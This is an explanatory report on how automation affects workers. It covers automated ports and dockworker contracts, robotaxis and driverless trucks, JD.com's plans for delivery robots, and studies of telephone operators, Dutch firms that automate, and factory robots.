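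Automated cranes are often slower than conventional ones. The UCLA Labor Center cites a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's in which some operators got 25 to 30 moves an hour from automated cranes and 30 to 40 from conventional ones. Nacht and Henry's claim that automated terminals work up to twice as fast refers to containers per paid hour, which can rise even with slower cranes because the terminals need fewer workers.

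Whether automated terminals save money is less certain. LBCT's conversion cost $1.4 billion, and a few American ports and operators told GAO that automated equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it may be worn out. Auckland abandoned its automation project in 2022 after productivity fell and several of its dockworkers died. A terminal that uses a third less labour per container but saves little overall is close to a so-so technology, so there is little reason to expect lower prices to bring the work back.

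### The West Coast contract: machines allowed, with minimum crews

In 1960, West Coast dockworkers agreed to let employers introduce labour-saving equipment in return for a share of the gains. Employers promised not to lay off the existing workforce, raised pay and offered early retirement on better pensions. In 2008 their union, the ILWU, accepted fully robotic terminals, and its members got the work of maintaining the new equipment.

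The current contract runs from 2022 to 2028. Employers keep the right to automate, but the Pacific Maritime Association and ILWU's *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document* sets minimum crews for terminals that introduce automated equipment. Existing local agreements still apply at the four Los Angeles and Long Beach terminals that had automated or planned to.

Remote crane operators work in pairs at a console. A terminal must order at least four operators for ship work, four for rail and four for the gate, plus another four when two or more of these overlap. Clerks must monitor the automated equipment and resolve its errors. There must be at least one mechanic for each ship or rail crane, one for every two automated stacking cranes or straddle carriers, and one for every four driverless vehicles.

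A hypothetical terminal with 12 ship cranes, 60 stacking cranes and 80 driverless vehicles would therefore need at least 62 mechanics, 20 of them for the vehicles, and 16 remote operators when ship, rail and gate work coincide. If each vehicle does the work of one tractor, the vehicles replace up to 80 drivers per shift, or up to four for each vehicle mechanic. With two shifts a day, the ratio could reach eight drivers per vehicle mechanic.

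Two other rules protect particular jobs. Employers may not use machines to fit or remove cones, which keeps basic longshore workers working under the cranes. They may also not control equipment from outside the terminal, so an operator in another city or country can't take over a remote crane job.

### The East and Gulf contract: no terminal without operators

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. The resulting contract covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, raises pay by 62 percent and runs until September 2030, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. Union members ratified it in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the contract gave ports more freedom to introduce new technology in exchange for commitments to the workforce.

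The *USMX-ILA Master Contract*, between the employers' alliance (USMX) and the dockworkers' union (ILA), is nevertheless much stricter than the West Coast contract. It bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated ship cranes.

| | West Coast, 2022–2028 | East and Gulf coasts, 2024–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles | Allowed | Banned if they work without human interaction |
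| Remote ship cranes | Operator must be on the terminal | Banned |
| Remote yard cranes | Allowed, with minimum crews for each type of work | Allowed, with one operator per new crane when ship and gate work overlap |
| Clerks | Extra clerks to monitor automated equipment | No automation or AI for clerical work |
| Repairs | Minimum number of mechanics | Union members keep the work, whatever powers the equipment |
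| Training | New centres for mechanics | Employers provide any training the new equipment requires |

The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it has, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Under the contract's crane rule, the new cranes need 36 operators when the port works ships and trucks at the same time. At LBCT's ratio of one person to 12 cranes, they would need three.

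The cranes are still worth buying because they stack containers more densely, so the employers' main gain is capacity. Labor Notes reported that the promise of one job per crane also covered cranes already in use, but the final text keeps the existing staffing for those cranes.

An employer that wants to introduce technology the contract doesn't ban has to notify the union before buying it, explain its effects, propose staffing and identify any new work by trade. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days, and after that an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The union can therefore delay a machine and bargain over the crew, but it can't permanently veto the technology. An employer caught breaking the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for local workers, and the union may stop work if the employer refuses to admit the violation.

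### Who got the new jobs

The new roles are remote crane operator, automation clerk and maintenance mechanic, and the contracts reserve most of them for union members. A representative of LBCT said in a promotional video that the man who used to drive a crane in the yard now works from an air-conditioned console. If four people control 48 cranes, only a few of the former drivers can have made that move. One person interviewed by the UCLA researchers relayed accounts from crane operators who found it hard to concentrate when the machine did most of the job, and one terminal told GAO that it went back to conventional cranes because its operators disliked the remote ones and worked more slowly with them.

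Mechanics are the best paid of the three. Since July 2026 they have earned $73.56 an hour on the West Coast, 25 percent above the basic rate of $58.85, according to the Pacific Maritime Association and ILWU's *ILWU/PMA Pacific Coast Longshore and Clerks' Agreement Memorandum of Understanding* (2022). Crane operators earn the top longshore skill rate, $64.65, so one who retrained as a mechanic would gain about $9 an hour.

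Few dockworkers seem to have become mechanics. A union representative told the UCLA researchers that mechanics' jobs were an "empty promise" because very few workers had retrained successfully. Other interviewees described training schemes that employers had proposed but never carried out. Mechanics who already belong to the union also have an advantage, since a letter between the Pacific Maritime Association and ILWU (2008) lets them transfer to new posts when a terminal opens. On the East Coast, the jobs that came with New Jersey's semi-automated cranes are in maintenance, according to Labor Notes.

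The West Coast contract also supports registered workers who don't retrain. Nacht and Henry report that eligible union members who can't find full-time work, for whatever reason, can receive up to 40 hours' pay a week until they retire. Those aged 59½ or over with at least ten years' service can retire on an unreduced pension if they apply by June 2027. No other group of workers in the cases covered so far had this kind of protection.

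Casual workers, who take whatever shifts are left and hope to qualify for registration, are the most exposed. More than 10,000 people are on the casual list at Los Angeles and Long Beach, though many work there only occasionally. They have no union vote or medical benefits. When a terminal needs fewer hours of work, it can call casuals less often instead of dismissing them, and they take longer to reach a registered job. This is a form of avoided hiring, and it affects the same kind of person as the school-leaver who would once have started as a meter reader.

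### A dispute at the gate in 2026

A strike threat in October 2026 showed how much bargaining power a small group of dockworkers can have. About 250 watchmen in ILWU Local 26, roughly 2 percent of the workforce at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, control the entry of trucks and employees at terminal gates and guard important cargo. A strike by them could have disrupted eight terminals from 1 November, as Schuler (2026) reported in *Strike Threat Looms at Eight Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Terminals*.

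The employers said those terminals handled more than half of the ports' cargo, including about 85 percent of Long Beach's, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). The two sides extended the contract to 20 November and continued talks with a federal mediator. The reported issues did not include automation, but the dispute could make automated gates more attractive to employers, because a terminal with an automated yard still stops if nobody lets the trucks in.

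Schuler (2026) reports in *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal* that more than 110 trade associations urged the two sides on 20 November to reach a deal. Dock unions in Australia, where the Sydney terminal lost half its staff, are also resisting automation and AI, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront*.

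## Drivers and driverless taxis, trucks and delivery vehicles

People drive nearly all the trucks that collect containers at automated port gates, as well as most American taxis and delivery vans. But driverless vehicles now carry paying passengers and commercial freight in parts of the US and China. Ride-hailing drivers' earnings have started to shift in the cities with the most driverless taxis, though the figures conflict. Driverless trucks are still too few to have a visible effect on employment.

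### Where driverless vehicles operate

The world's fleet of commercial robotaxis, or driverless taxis, more than doubled during 2025 to about 8,000 cars in roughly 20 cities, according to International Energy Agency figures in Salvador (2026), *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*. The largest operator is Waymo, a sister company of Google. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. If a full-time driver completes two trips an hour for 40 hours a week, half a million rides would take about 6,250 drivers.

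California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November after several entered construction zones, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. Waymo has since paused freeway rides across the country while it reviews the cars' performance, but it still serves city streets. For now, the pause probably leaves more of the airport runs and other long, well-paid trips to human drivers.

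In China, the technology company Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, was giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, by Baidu's count. Chinese companies are also trying out driverless delivery. The online retailer JD.com has robots carrying food at Shenzhen's airport and driverless vehicles on some suburban routes, according to InternetUA's *Голова JD.com заявив, що роботи можуть повністю замінити 700 тисяч кур'єрів компанії* (2026).

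Driverless freight in the US is much smaller. Pittsburgh-based Aurora Innovation runs ten routes linking Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, Laredo, El Paso and Phoenix, according to TTNews' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). Its trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so Aurora's total since its May 2025 launch equals about four drivers' work for a year.

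Aurora expected to have more than 200 driverless trucks running by the end of 2026 (Aurora, 2026). Its second-generation trucks cost half as much to equip as its first-generation trucks. Hirschbach, a large freight carrier, has signed a preliminary agreement to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system, with deliveries starting in 2027.

### Why the motorway is easier to automate

A driver's job includes several tasks besides driving, and the mix varies from one kind of driver to another.

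| Task | Long-haul trucker | Taxi driver | Parcel courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Hours on the same motorway | City streets, a new route each time | City streets, with a stop every few minutes |
| Loading | Often done by warehouse staff | Some luggage | Every parcel, to the door |
| Paperwork | Freight documents, now mostly electronic | Done by the app | Proof of delivery |
| Customer contact | Little | Throughout the trip | Brief, at each door |
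| Problems on the way | Tyres, inspections, loose cargo | Illness, lost property, open doors | Wrong addresses, nobody home |

Long-haul trucking is easier to automate than parcel delivery. Motorways have no pedestrians or traffic lights, and a truck that runs between Dallas and Houston every day passes the same junctions each time. It can also drive for about four hours between freight terminals without anyone having to load or deliver goods. A courier with 150 stops in a ten-hour day makes one every four minutes on average. A self-driving van would save the courier the driving time, but someone would still have to carry the parcels.

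Developers of driverless trucks have mostly chosen a transfer-hub model. A local driver takes the trailer from the warehouse to a terminal near the motorway, the driverless truck hauls it to a terminal near the destination, and another local driver finishes the trip. Volvo's driverless service for the logistics company DSV runs between Aurora's terminals in Dallas and Houston.

Motorway driving has taken far longer to automate than its simplicity suggests. Paxton describes the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed driverless-truck start-ups. A heavy truck needs a long distance to stop, and a mistake at 65 miles an hour can kill people. Even familiar motorways change, and Waymo has had trouble with construction zones.

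### What has happened to ride-hailing drivers

Most ride-hailing drivers are independent contractors, so a platform such as Uber doesn't have to lay anyone off when demand falls. Instead, drivers wait longer between trips and earn less, much as casual dockworkers get fewer shifts at an automated terminal.

The best figures come from Gridwise, whose app drivers use to track their earnings. In its first results, drivers' hourly pay fell 6.9 percent in San Francisco, 5.3 percent in Austin, 4.7 percent in Los Angeles and 3.8 percent in Phoenix between July 2024 and July 2025, while it rose 1 percent nationally, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*.

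Gridwise (2026) covers five robotaxi cities up to the end of 2025. Trips per hour there fell 5.32 percent in a year, compared with 2.56 percent nationwide. For a driver who used to complete 80 trips a week, the difference is about two trips a week. In Los Angeles, where trips per hour fell nearly 10 percent, the difference from the national figure is about six.

Comparing these cities with the national trend is only a rough way to measure Waymo's effect. Waymo chose the cities, which may differ from the rest of the country in other ways, and a rise in the number of drivers would also lower trips per hour. The 5.3 percent fall in hourly pay in Austin is hard to attribute to robotaxis, because Waymo opened to Uber's customers there only in March 2025, four months before the end of the period measured. By the end of 2025, Austin was no longer among the cities where Gridwise found hourly pay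 falling.

Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, which runs to the second quarter of 2026, is less gloomy, at least for San Francisco, where drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter than two years earlier. The median price that riders paid stayed at $16.95, but the platforms' median fee, the part they keep, fell from $3.10 a trip to $1.64. If drivers received all of that difference, their pay per trip would rise by about a tenth, which is most of the gain. Uber and Lyft may have cut their fees to keep drivers and riders from leaving while Waymo competes with them.

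| Change, second quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | Five robotaxi cities | Nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's share of the fare | −17.6% | +6.9% |
| Platform's fee per trip | −13.8% | +19.2% |
| Bonus pay per trip | +186% | +41% |

Drivers in Los Angeles have not had the same relief. The platforms' share of the fare fell only 3.3 percent there, against 46.3 percent in San Francisco, and drivers have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*. The data firm YipitData estimates that robotaxis have 15 percent of the value of ride bookings in each city and 16 percent in Phoenix, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*. Something besides robotaxis' market share must therefore explain why drivers in Los Angeles and San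 Francisco fared so differently.

A robotaxi ride doesn't always replace a ride with a human driver. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared Uber customers who had started using Waymo with others in the same cities. Both groups cut their Uber trips at nearly the same rate between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the Waymo users' total trips rose. That suggests many of their Waymo rides were additional trips rather than replacements for Uber trips. But the comparison included only 268 Waymo users, all early adopters and unusually heavy users, and later customers may behave differently.

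*Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a union representing Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta says Waymo is lowering their pay. Passengers there book Waymo's cars through Uber, so Uber decides which trips go to human drivers. That choice may affect drivers more than the number of driverless cars does. Research summarised in the UCLA Anderson Review found that adding driverless cars to a platform's fleet can harm or benefit drivers, depending on how the platform assigns rides.

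Robotaxis have probably taken some trips from drivers in Los Angeles, but nobody has yet shown how many. Gridwise says its analysis can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in the market. These figures also don't count drivers, so it isn't possible to say whether robotaxis have caused anyone to leave the occupation.

The effect on drivers will depend largely on prices. Gridwise cites projections by S&P Global that robotaxis probably need to charge about $1 a mile to be profitable at scale, while rides with human drivers cost around $3.25. A price cut of that size would create many new trips, but hardly any human driver could afford to drive them at that price. S&P doesn't expect robotaxis to overtake human ride-hailing in the US until about 2041.

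### Estimates of trucking jobs at risk

Researchers who looked at what drivers do estimated that driverless trucks threatened far fewer American jobs than the two or three million that news reports often warned about in the 2010s. That is roughly the number of people who drive a truck or delivery van for a living.

The sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated in *Driverless?* (2018) that 294,000 long-distance trucking jobs were most at risk. He assumed the transfer-hub model and left out drivers with specialised tasks, such as hauling tanks or strapping down machinery. Of these jobs, 83,000 were among the best in the industry, at parcel companies and at carriers that combine several customers' shipments in one trailer. These firms already move freight between their own terminals, so they need few changes to use driverless trucks. The other 211,000 had moderate or poor pay.

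The economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco reached a similar range of 300,000 to 400,000 in *Truck-Driving Jobs* (2020). They corrected the popular figure by excluding people whom the statistics group with truckers but who mostly deliver or sell things, and by accounting for the work truckers do outside the cab.

Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav (2022) estimated how many hours of work, rather than jobs, driverless trucks would affect. Their estimate depends mainly on where the trucks can run. If they can run only in the southern states, where most companies test them, they would affect about 10 percent of long-haul driving hours. If they can run anywhere in any weather, the share rises to 94 percent.

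| Estimate | Main assumption | At risk |
|---|---|---|
| Viscelli | Hub-to-hub driving; no specialised freight | 294,000 jobs |
| Gittleman and Monaco | Only long-haul driving automated | 300,000–400,000 jobs |
| Mohan and Vaishnav, low | Southern states only | 10% of long-haul hours |
| Mohan and Vaishnav, high | All states, all weather | 94% of long-haul hours |

These estimates are all of how much work the technology could take over, and they give no dates, so the slow start doesn't refute them. Aurora's ten routes are in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, which matches the low case, but they cover only a handful of the South's freight corridors.

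No one can yet show that driverless trucks have affected trucking employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were about 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers in 2024 and projected that the number would grow about 4 percent by 2034. A driverless truck can run for most of the day, while federal rules limit a person to 11 hours at the wheel before a long rest, so each truck might do the work of two or three drivers. Aurora's planned 200 trucks would then replace 400 to 600 drivers, or about 0.02 percent of the total, which is far less than the change caused by a recession or a good year for imports.

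Attrition could offset the jobs lost to a much larger driverless fleet. The bureau's projection implies that about 10 percent of heavy-truck drivers leave the occupation each year. If that rate applies to Viscelli's 294,000 drivers, about 29,000 would leave annually, and even a few thousand new driverless trucks a year would not force carriers to dismiss anyone. As with cashiers, the loss would fall mostly on people not yet hired, though drivers on a particular route might still lose their jobs.

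### Will local driving make up for it?

Mohan and Vaishnav, who also interviewed truckers and others in the industry, concluded that extra short-haul work was unlikely to replace the long-haul hours lost to driverless trucks, though developers often say the trucks will create local jobs at the hubs.

Rough arithmetic supports them. Suppose a trucker going from Dallas to Houston spends four hours on the motorway and half an hour on local roads at each end, five hours in all. With hubs, a local driver at each end might need an hour, including the time to swap trailers and drive back, so the trip takes two hours of paid work instead of five. Fort Worth to Phoenix takes about 16 hours on the motorway, so paid work on that route would fall from 17 hours to two, and freight there would have to grow more than eightfold to restore it.

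Drivers in the local jobs around hubs could sleep at home, but Viscelli warned that these jobs could pay less than the best long-haul jobs they replace. Many truckers who collect containers at ports already work as contractors and pay for their own trucks, and carriers could staff the hubs in the same way.

### Remote assistants, depot staff and roadside crews

When a robotaxi can't interpret something, such as a van blocking the lane, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant looks at the camera feeds and answers the question or suggests a path, but the car still drives itself. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for some 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. Staffing 70 positions around the clock takes about 300 full-time workers.

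Remote support for driverless vehicles can move to wherever labour is cheap, as the checking of Amazon's cashierless sales moved to India. West Coast dockworkers have a contract that keeps remote crane operators on the terminal, but ride-hailing drivers have no similar protection.

Most of the other new work is physical and local. Depot staff charge, clean and inspect the cars. Some of them used to drive for Lyft (Landymore, 2026, *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*). One depot worker told Reist (2026, *Cleaning Up Poop*) that staff had found something worse than human faeces on a back seat. Drivers used to do this cleaning unpaid, between trips. A robotaxi can't drive off if a passenger leaves a door open, so in early 2026 Waymo was paying food couriers in Atlanta to close them. One offer was $6.25, plus $5 once the door was shut.

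A robotaxi's labour savings depend on the total number of people needed to run it. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, had 1.5 operations workers per car. If a robotaxi completes 150 trips a week and a full-time driver completes 80, the car does the work of just under two drivers. With Cruise's staffing, it would save only a fifth of the labour, before counting the cost of the sensors, which would make it close to a so-so technology. Waymo has only about 0.1 remote assistants per car, but that figure excludes depot staff.

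Driverless trucks need fewer people per mile than driverless taxis, since they carry no passengers and stop less often. Aurora sends one of its own staff if a truck has a blown tyre. On longer routes, a roadside assistance specialist sometimes rides in the back of the cab. Aurora says these employees don't watch the driving, but the company is still paying someone to travel with the truck. Fitting out the vehicles also creates work. Roush Industries installs Aurora's equipment and expected to deliver 20 trucks a week by the end of 2026.

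### The demand for a human on board

The Teamsters, the main truckers' union, want a trained person in every heavy driverless truck. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills to require one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. On 28 April 2026, the state lifted its ban on testing driverless vehicles heavier than 10,000 pounds.

Teamsters California sued on 5 August to have the new rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The union argues that the motor vehicle department avoided its duty to study and publish the economic impact of driverless trucks and didn't properly weigh the danger to other road users. Days later the department gave its first permits to the developers Aurora and Kodiak. For now the permits require a safety driver behind the wheel, so no trucker in California has lost work because of them.

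Companies respond mainly by citing safety and the difficulty of hiring. Aurora reported no collisions caused by its system in its first 250,000 driverless miles. This is encouraging, but 250,000 miles are too few to show much about fatal crashes, which heavy trucks with human drivers have only about once in 60 million miles. Paxton writes that long hours and licensing costs put people off the job despite good wages. Drivers might answer that shorter hours would attract more of them, and that a shortage of drivers between El Paso and Phoenix doesn't help someone who loses a good parcel route elsewhere.

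The truck maker Paccar, rather than the union, has so far done the most to keep people in the cab. Two weeks after Aurora's first driverless runs in May 2025, Paccar asked Aurora to put observers back in the Paccar trucks it was using. In July 2026 Paccar's chief executive said the company did not plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks yet, according to TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora's new driverless fleet uses trucks made by International.

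Requiring a human observer removes most of the wage savings, much as the East Coast port contract does by requiring an operator for each new crane. The dispute is therefore about jobs as well as safety, even when both sides mention only safety.

### JD.com and its 700,000 delivery workers

JD.com's founder, Liu Qiangdong, told a business forum on 21 June 2026 that robots would eventually make all deliveries and the company would not need couriers. He added that he didn't want its roughly 700,000 front-line logistics workers to lose their jobs and incomes, according to 蕃新聞's *未來送貨靠機器人 劉強東：不會讓70萬物流人員失業* (2026).

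JD.com has a retraining scheme called the Nirvana Plan, under which about 120 schools have agreed to teach its workers, in batches, to repair and maintain delivery robots. The company also promises to avoid layoffs as far as possible. InternetUA, citing the Financial Times, reports that JD.com has more than 80 training centres and has talked of deploying up to 3 million robots, 1 million driverless vehicles and 100,000 drones within five years.

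If JD.com deployed all 4.1 million machines and kept all 700,000 people to look after them, each person would have about six. The West Coast port contract requires one mechanic for every four driverless vehicles, so that ratio is plausible for heavy equipment under a strong union, but it would be very generous staffing for small delivery robots. If each technician looked after 50 machines, JD.com would need 82,000 technicians, about one in eight of its present workers. Critics quoted by 蕃新聞 also object that repair work usually employs far fewer people than the machines replace.

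The pledge also conflicts with the reason for buying the robots. If JD.com kept everyone at the same pay, it would save nothing on wages and would also have to pay for the robots, unless it delivered many more parcels. It can keep its promise more cheaply by not replacing couriers who quit, so that only those who stay would need training. Liu has given no date for the change. Couriers will still be needed for some time to deliver to old apartment blocks, cross rough ground and handle awkward goods. Even if a robot can bring a parcel to the street door, someone has to carry it upstairs when the building has no lift.

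## What happens to workers whose jobs are automated

Economists have followed some groups of workers for years by matching their census, tax and benefit records. Unlike counts of jobs in an occupation, these records show who lost income when a machine took over the work. Nobody followed Pennsylvania's toll collectors after the turnpike laid them off, so there is no record of how many found work or what their new jobs paid.

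### Telephone operators and the dial

In the early decades of the American telephone, operators connected nearly every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. One exchange served up to 10,000 subscribers, or nearly 50 million possible pairs of callers, and connecting them by hand became much more expensive as the network grew. In 1919 AT&T, the dominant telephone company, began switching to dial telephones. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where switches moved to connect the two lines.

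Telephone operators made up about 2 percent of working women in 1920, close to the share of all American workers who are cashiers today. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied how the switch to dial telephones affected them. AT&T's regional companies switched one city at a time, often for reasons particular to each company. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, got it in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 cities that switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not. They included only cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched at once.

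If AT&T had chosen cities where other jobs were plentiful, the comparison would make automation look misleadingly harmless. Feigenbaum and Gross found that a city's size predicted the switch far better than anything else about it, so they allowed trends to differ by city size. Their results also held when they controlled for expected job growth.

After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. To find out what happened to the women already at the switchboards, Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next. This is hard because most women changed their surname when they married, so the researchers used family trees on FamilySearch, a genealogy website where descendants had already linked the records. They followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, about one in six of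 those they were looking for. They weighted the results to correct for some kinds of women being harder to trace.

They compared these operators with operators in cities that had not switched, and with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators from the cities that switched were less likely to be operators and less likely to be working at all. Those who were working were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. Some had found other jobs in the telephone industry, but others, especially older ones, had left the workforce.

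The switch hurt serving operators badly, which is a little surprising because AT&T could in principle have relied on attrition. Company memos put operator turnover at up to 40 percent a year, and preparing an exchange took two or three years. If 40 percent left each year without being replaced, 64 percent would be gone after two years and 78 percent after three, roughly the cut that the dial made possible. But a manual exchange, like a toll booth, needed its staff until the day it closed. The average turnover rate also doesn't describe the women who stayed. Telephone work was one of the few jobs open to women that could become a career, and those who wanted to keep it had the most to lose.

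Some experienced telephone operators kept their jobs. The telephone companies still needed people for long-distance calls, directory information and emergencies, and this work was more complex. The share of the industry's operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell from 59 percent in 1930 to 28 percent in 1940. The companies also needed technicians for the dial equipment, but they mostly gave those jobs to men.

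### Why younger women fared better

Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that automating telephone switchboards may have eliminated a first job for 10 to 15 percent of the women in the most affected age groups, because so many young women spent a year or two as operators. Yet the share of young women in work did not fall in the cities that automated. More of them took typing and secretarial jobs, which paid about as well, and others took lower-paid jobs in food service.

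Younger women had an advantage over women already working as operators, since they had no years of experience to lose and could choose another line of work from the start. Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations for why employers hired them. Wages for young women don't seem to have fallen, though the wage data are thin, and dial telephones did not raise productivity enough to create many jobs elsewhere. Young white women don't seem to have simply pushed others out of office work either.

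The evidence from the telephone case best fits the explanation that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. This is one of the clearest examples of the "new tasks" effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework.

But in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, or where the Great Depression had left demand weak, new jobs don't seem to have made up for the lost ones. A young woman's prospects after the switch therefore depended a good deal on whether other local employers were expanding.

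### Dutch firms before and after they automate

Dutch administrative records show which firm employs each person and for how many days, so unlike censuses taken ten years apart, they can show how long a worker went without work. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) links these records to an annual survey of how much firms pay outside specialists for automation. The data cover about 5 million workers a year from 2000 to 2016. The survey doesn't identify the technology, but the spending includes self-service checkouts and warehouse systems, so the study is more relevant to shops and warehouses than most research on factory robots.

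In a 2020 draft of the same paper, Bessen and colleagues found that employment grew about 2 percent a year faster at firms that automate than at other firms. Comparing workers at the two kinds of firm would therefore mix up the effect of automation with the effect of working for a faster-growing company.

Bessen and colleagues got around this by using the timing of the spending. Firms tend to concentrate large automation outlays in single years, so the researchers looked for spikes, which they defined as years when a firm's inflation-adjusted automation spending was at least three times its average in its other years. In the draft, 29 percent of firms had at least one spike, and most of those had only one.

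Bessen and colleagues studied workers who had been at their firm for at least three years when it had an automation spike. They compared them with workers who had also been at their firm for at least three years, but whose firm had its spike five or more years later. They matched the two groups by industry, calendar year and previous pay. The difference-in-differences estimate is the gap that opened between the groups after the first group's firms automated.

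In the published version, that gap adds up over five years to 9 percent of one year's earnings. The draft estimated 10 percent, or about €4,000, with the yearly gap growing from 1 percent of annual earnings in the year of the spike to 3 percent four years later.

### Why the loss comes mainly from days without work

Bessen and colleagues attribute the lost earnings to fewer days worked. In the fifth year, according to the draft, 12.5 percent of workers at automating firms left their firm, against 8.8 percent in the comparison group. Over the five years, the automating firms' workers spent about 13 more days without a job than the comparison group. Those who were working earned about the same per day as they would have without automation.

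That last result differs from what usually happens after a mass layoff, in which a firm dismisses at least 30 percent of its long-serving staff at once. Dutch workers who lose their jobs that way earn less even after they find new ones. Workers left the automating firms gradually, so they probably did not all compete for the same local vacancies at the same time. If that explains the difference, the toll collectors Pennsylvania laid off in one announcement may have fared worse than the Dutch average.

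The 13 days explain at most about half of the draft's 10 percent loss, because they are less than 4 percent of a calendar year, or 5 percent of a 260-day working year. The rest probably comes from small falls in daily pay that the data are too noisy to confirm. The records don't show hours, so a worker who moved from full days to shorter ones would also appear to earn less per day.

The 9 percent is also an average over everyone who had been at the firm for three years, including the majority who stayed and may have lost nothing. If automation pushed out one worker in ten and the entire loss fell on them, each would have lost 90 percent of a year's pay.

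### Who lost most, and how far benefits helped

Losses were larger for older workers, those with a mid-level education and those at smaller firms. In the draft, workers who earned less than others their age also seemed to lose more, while people hired within the previous three years had no measurable losses. Bessen and colleagues suggest that recent hires had built up fewer skills that were useful only at that firm. Another possibility is that firms hired them with the new equipment in mind.

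The Public Policy Institute's *Automation and Employment* (2025), a summary of the published paper, reports that employment at firms with fewer than 500 workers was about 20 percent lower four years after the spike than it would otherwise have been. At larger firms, the fall was too small to distinguish from zero, and wages rose by about 5 percent. Part of the reason may be that large firms have more departments to which they can move workers whose tasks have been automated.

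Benefits replaced little of the lost wages, even though Dutch workers could at that time claim unemployment benefit for up to 38 months. In the draft, the average worker received about €600 more in benefits over the five years, or 15 percent of the €4,000 in lost wages. Nearly all of the increase was unemployment benefit.

The €600 leaves out pensions, so it understates what some older workers received. Four years after the spike, the share of workers in early retirement was 0.3 percentage points higher than the 1.7 percent in the comparison group, a small number of people but an increase of almost a fifth. Some early retirees may have been glad to leave, as some of the Massachusetts toll collectors presumably were, and others may have given up looking for work, but the records don't distinguish between the two.

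### Growing firms that still lose long-serving workers

Firms that automate can grow faster than others and still be bad places for long-serving staff. Bessen, Goos and colleagues found in *Firm-Level Automation* that automating firms had faster growth in both employment and revenue, but that their employment growth slowed markedly around the spike in automation. Both can be true if these firms were already expanding before they automated. A firm that has grown 2 percent a year faster than its competitors for ten years is about 22 percent larger than it would have been at their pace, so it can lose some of that lead and still be ahead.

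Growth in a firm's total headcount can also hide who leaves and who arrives. If a warehouse loses 50 long-serving packers and hires 60 new people to handle more orders, its headcount rises by ten, but the packers who left are no better off.

When Bessen and colleagues applied the same method to spikes in computer purchases, they found no loss of earnings for long-serving workers. Computers in this survey are general-purpose machines that users can program themselves. An office may well buy them so that its staff can do more, whereas a shop buys self-checkout machines so that customers do part of the cashier's job.

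### Factory robots in the US and Germany

Studies of automating firms miss the jobs that disappear at their rivals, so economists who study factory robots have compared whole regions instead. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in 2020 that employment and wages fell in American areas more exposed to robots, with the largest losses in manufacturing, in blue-collar occupations, and among low- and middle-skilled workers. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in 2021 that robots also reduced manufacturing jobs and wages in exposed parts of Germany, but employment fell less than in the US, and growth in other industries in the same areas made up for the lost jobs. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) includes both results in its review of earlier research.

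The net effect on jobs in a region therefore depends on how many jobs the factories cut and how many other employers add. Exports may explain part of the difference in how many jobs factories cut. Germany sells a large share of its cars and machinery abroad, so a German factory that cuts its costs with robots can win foreign customers and keep more of its workers. Some of the jobs lost to German robots would then be in other countries, which a study of German regions doesn't cover.

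In a study of telephone operators, young women found other work after dial telephones replaced operators, except where local demand was weak or factories dominated the town. Displaced workers in American factory towns with few growing service employers may have had similar trouble finding work.

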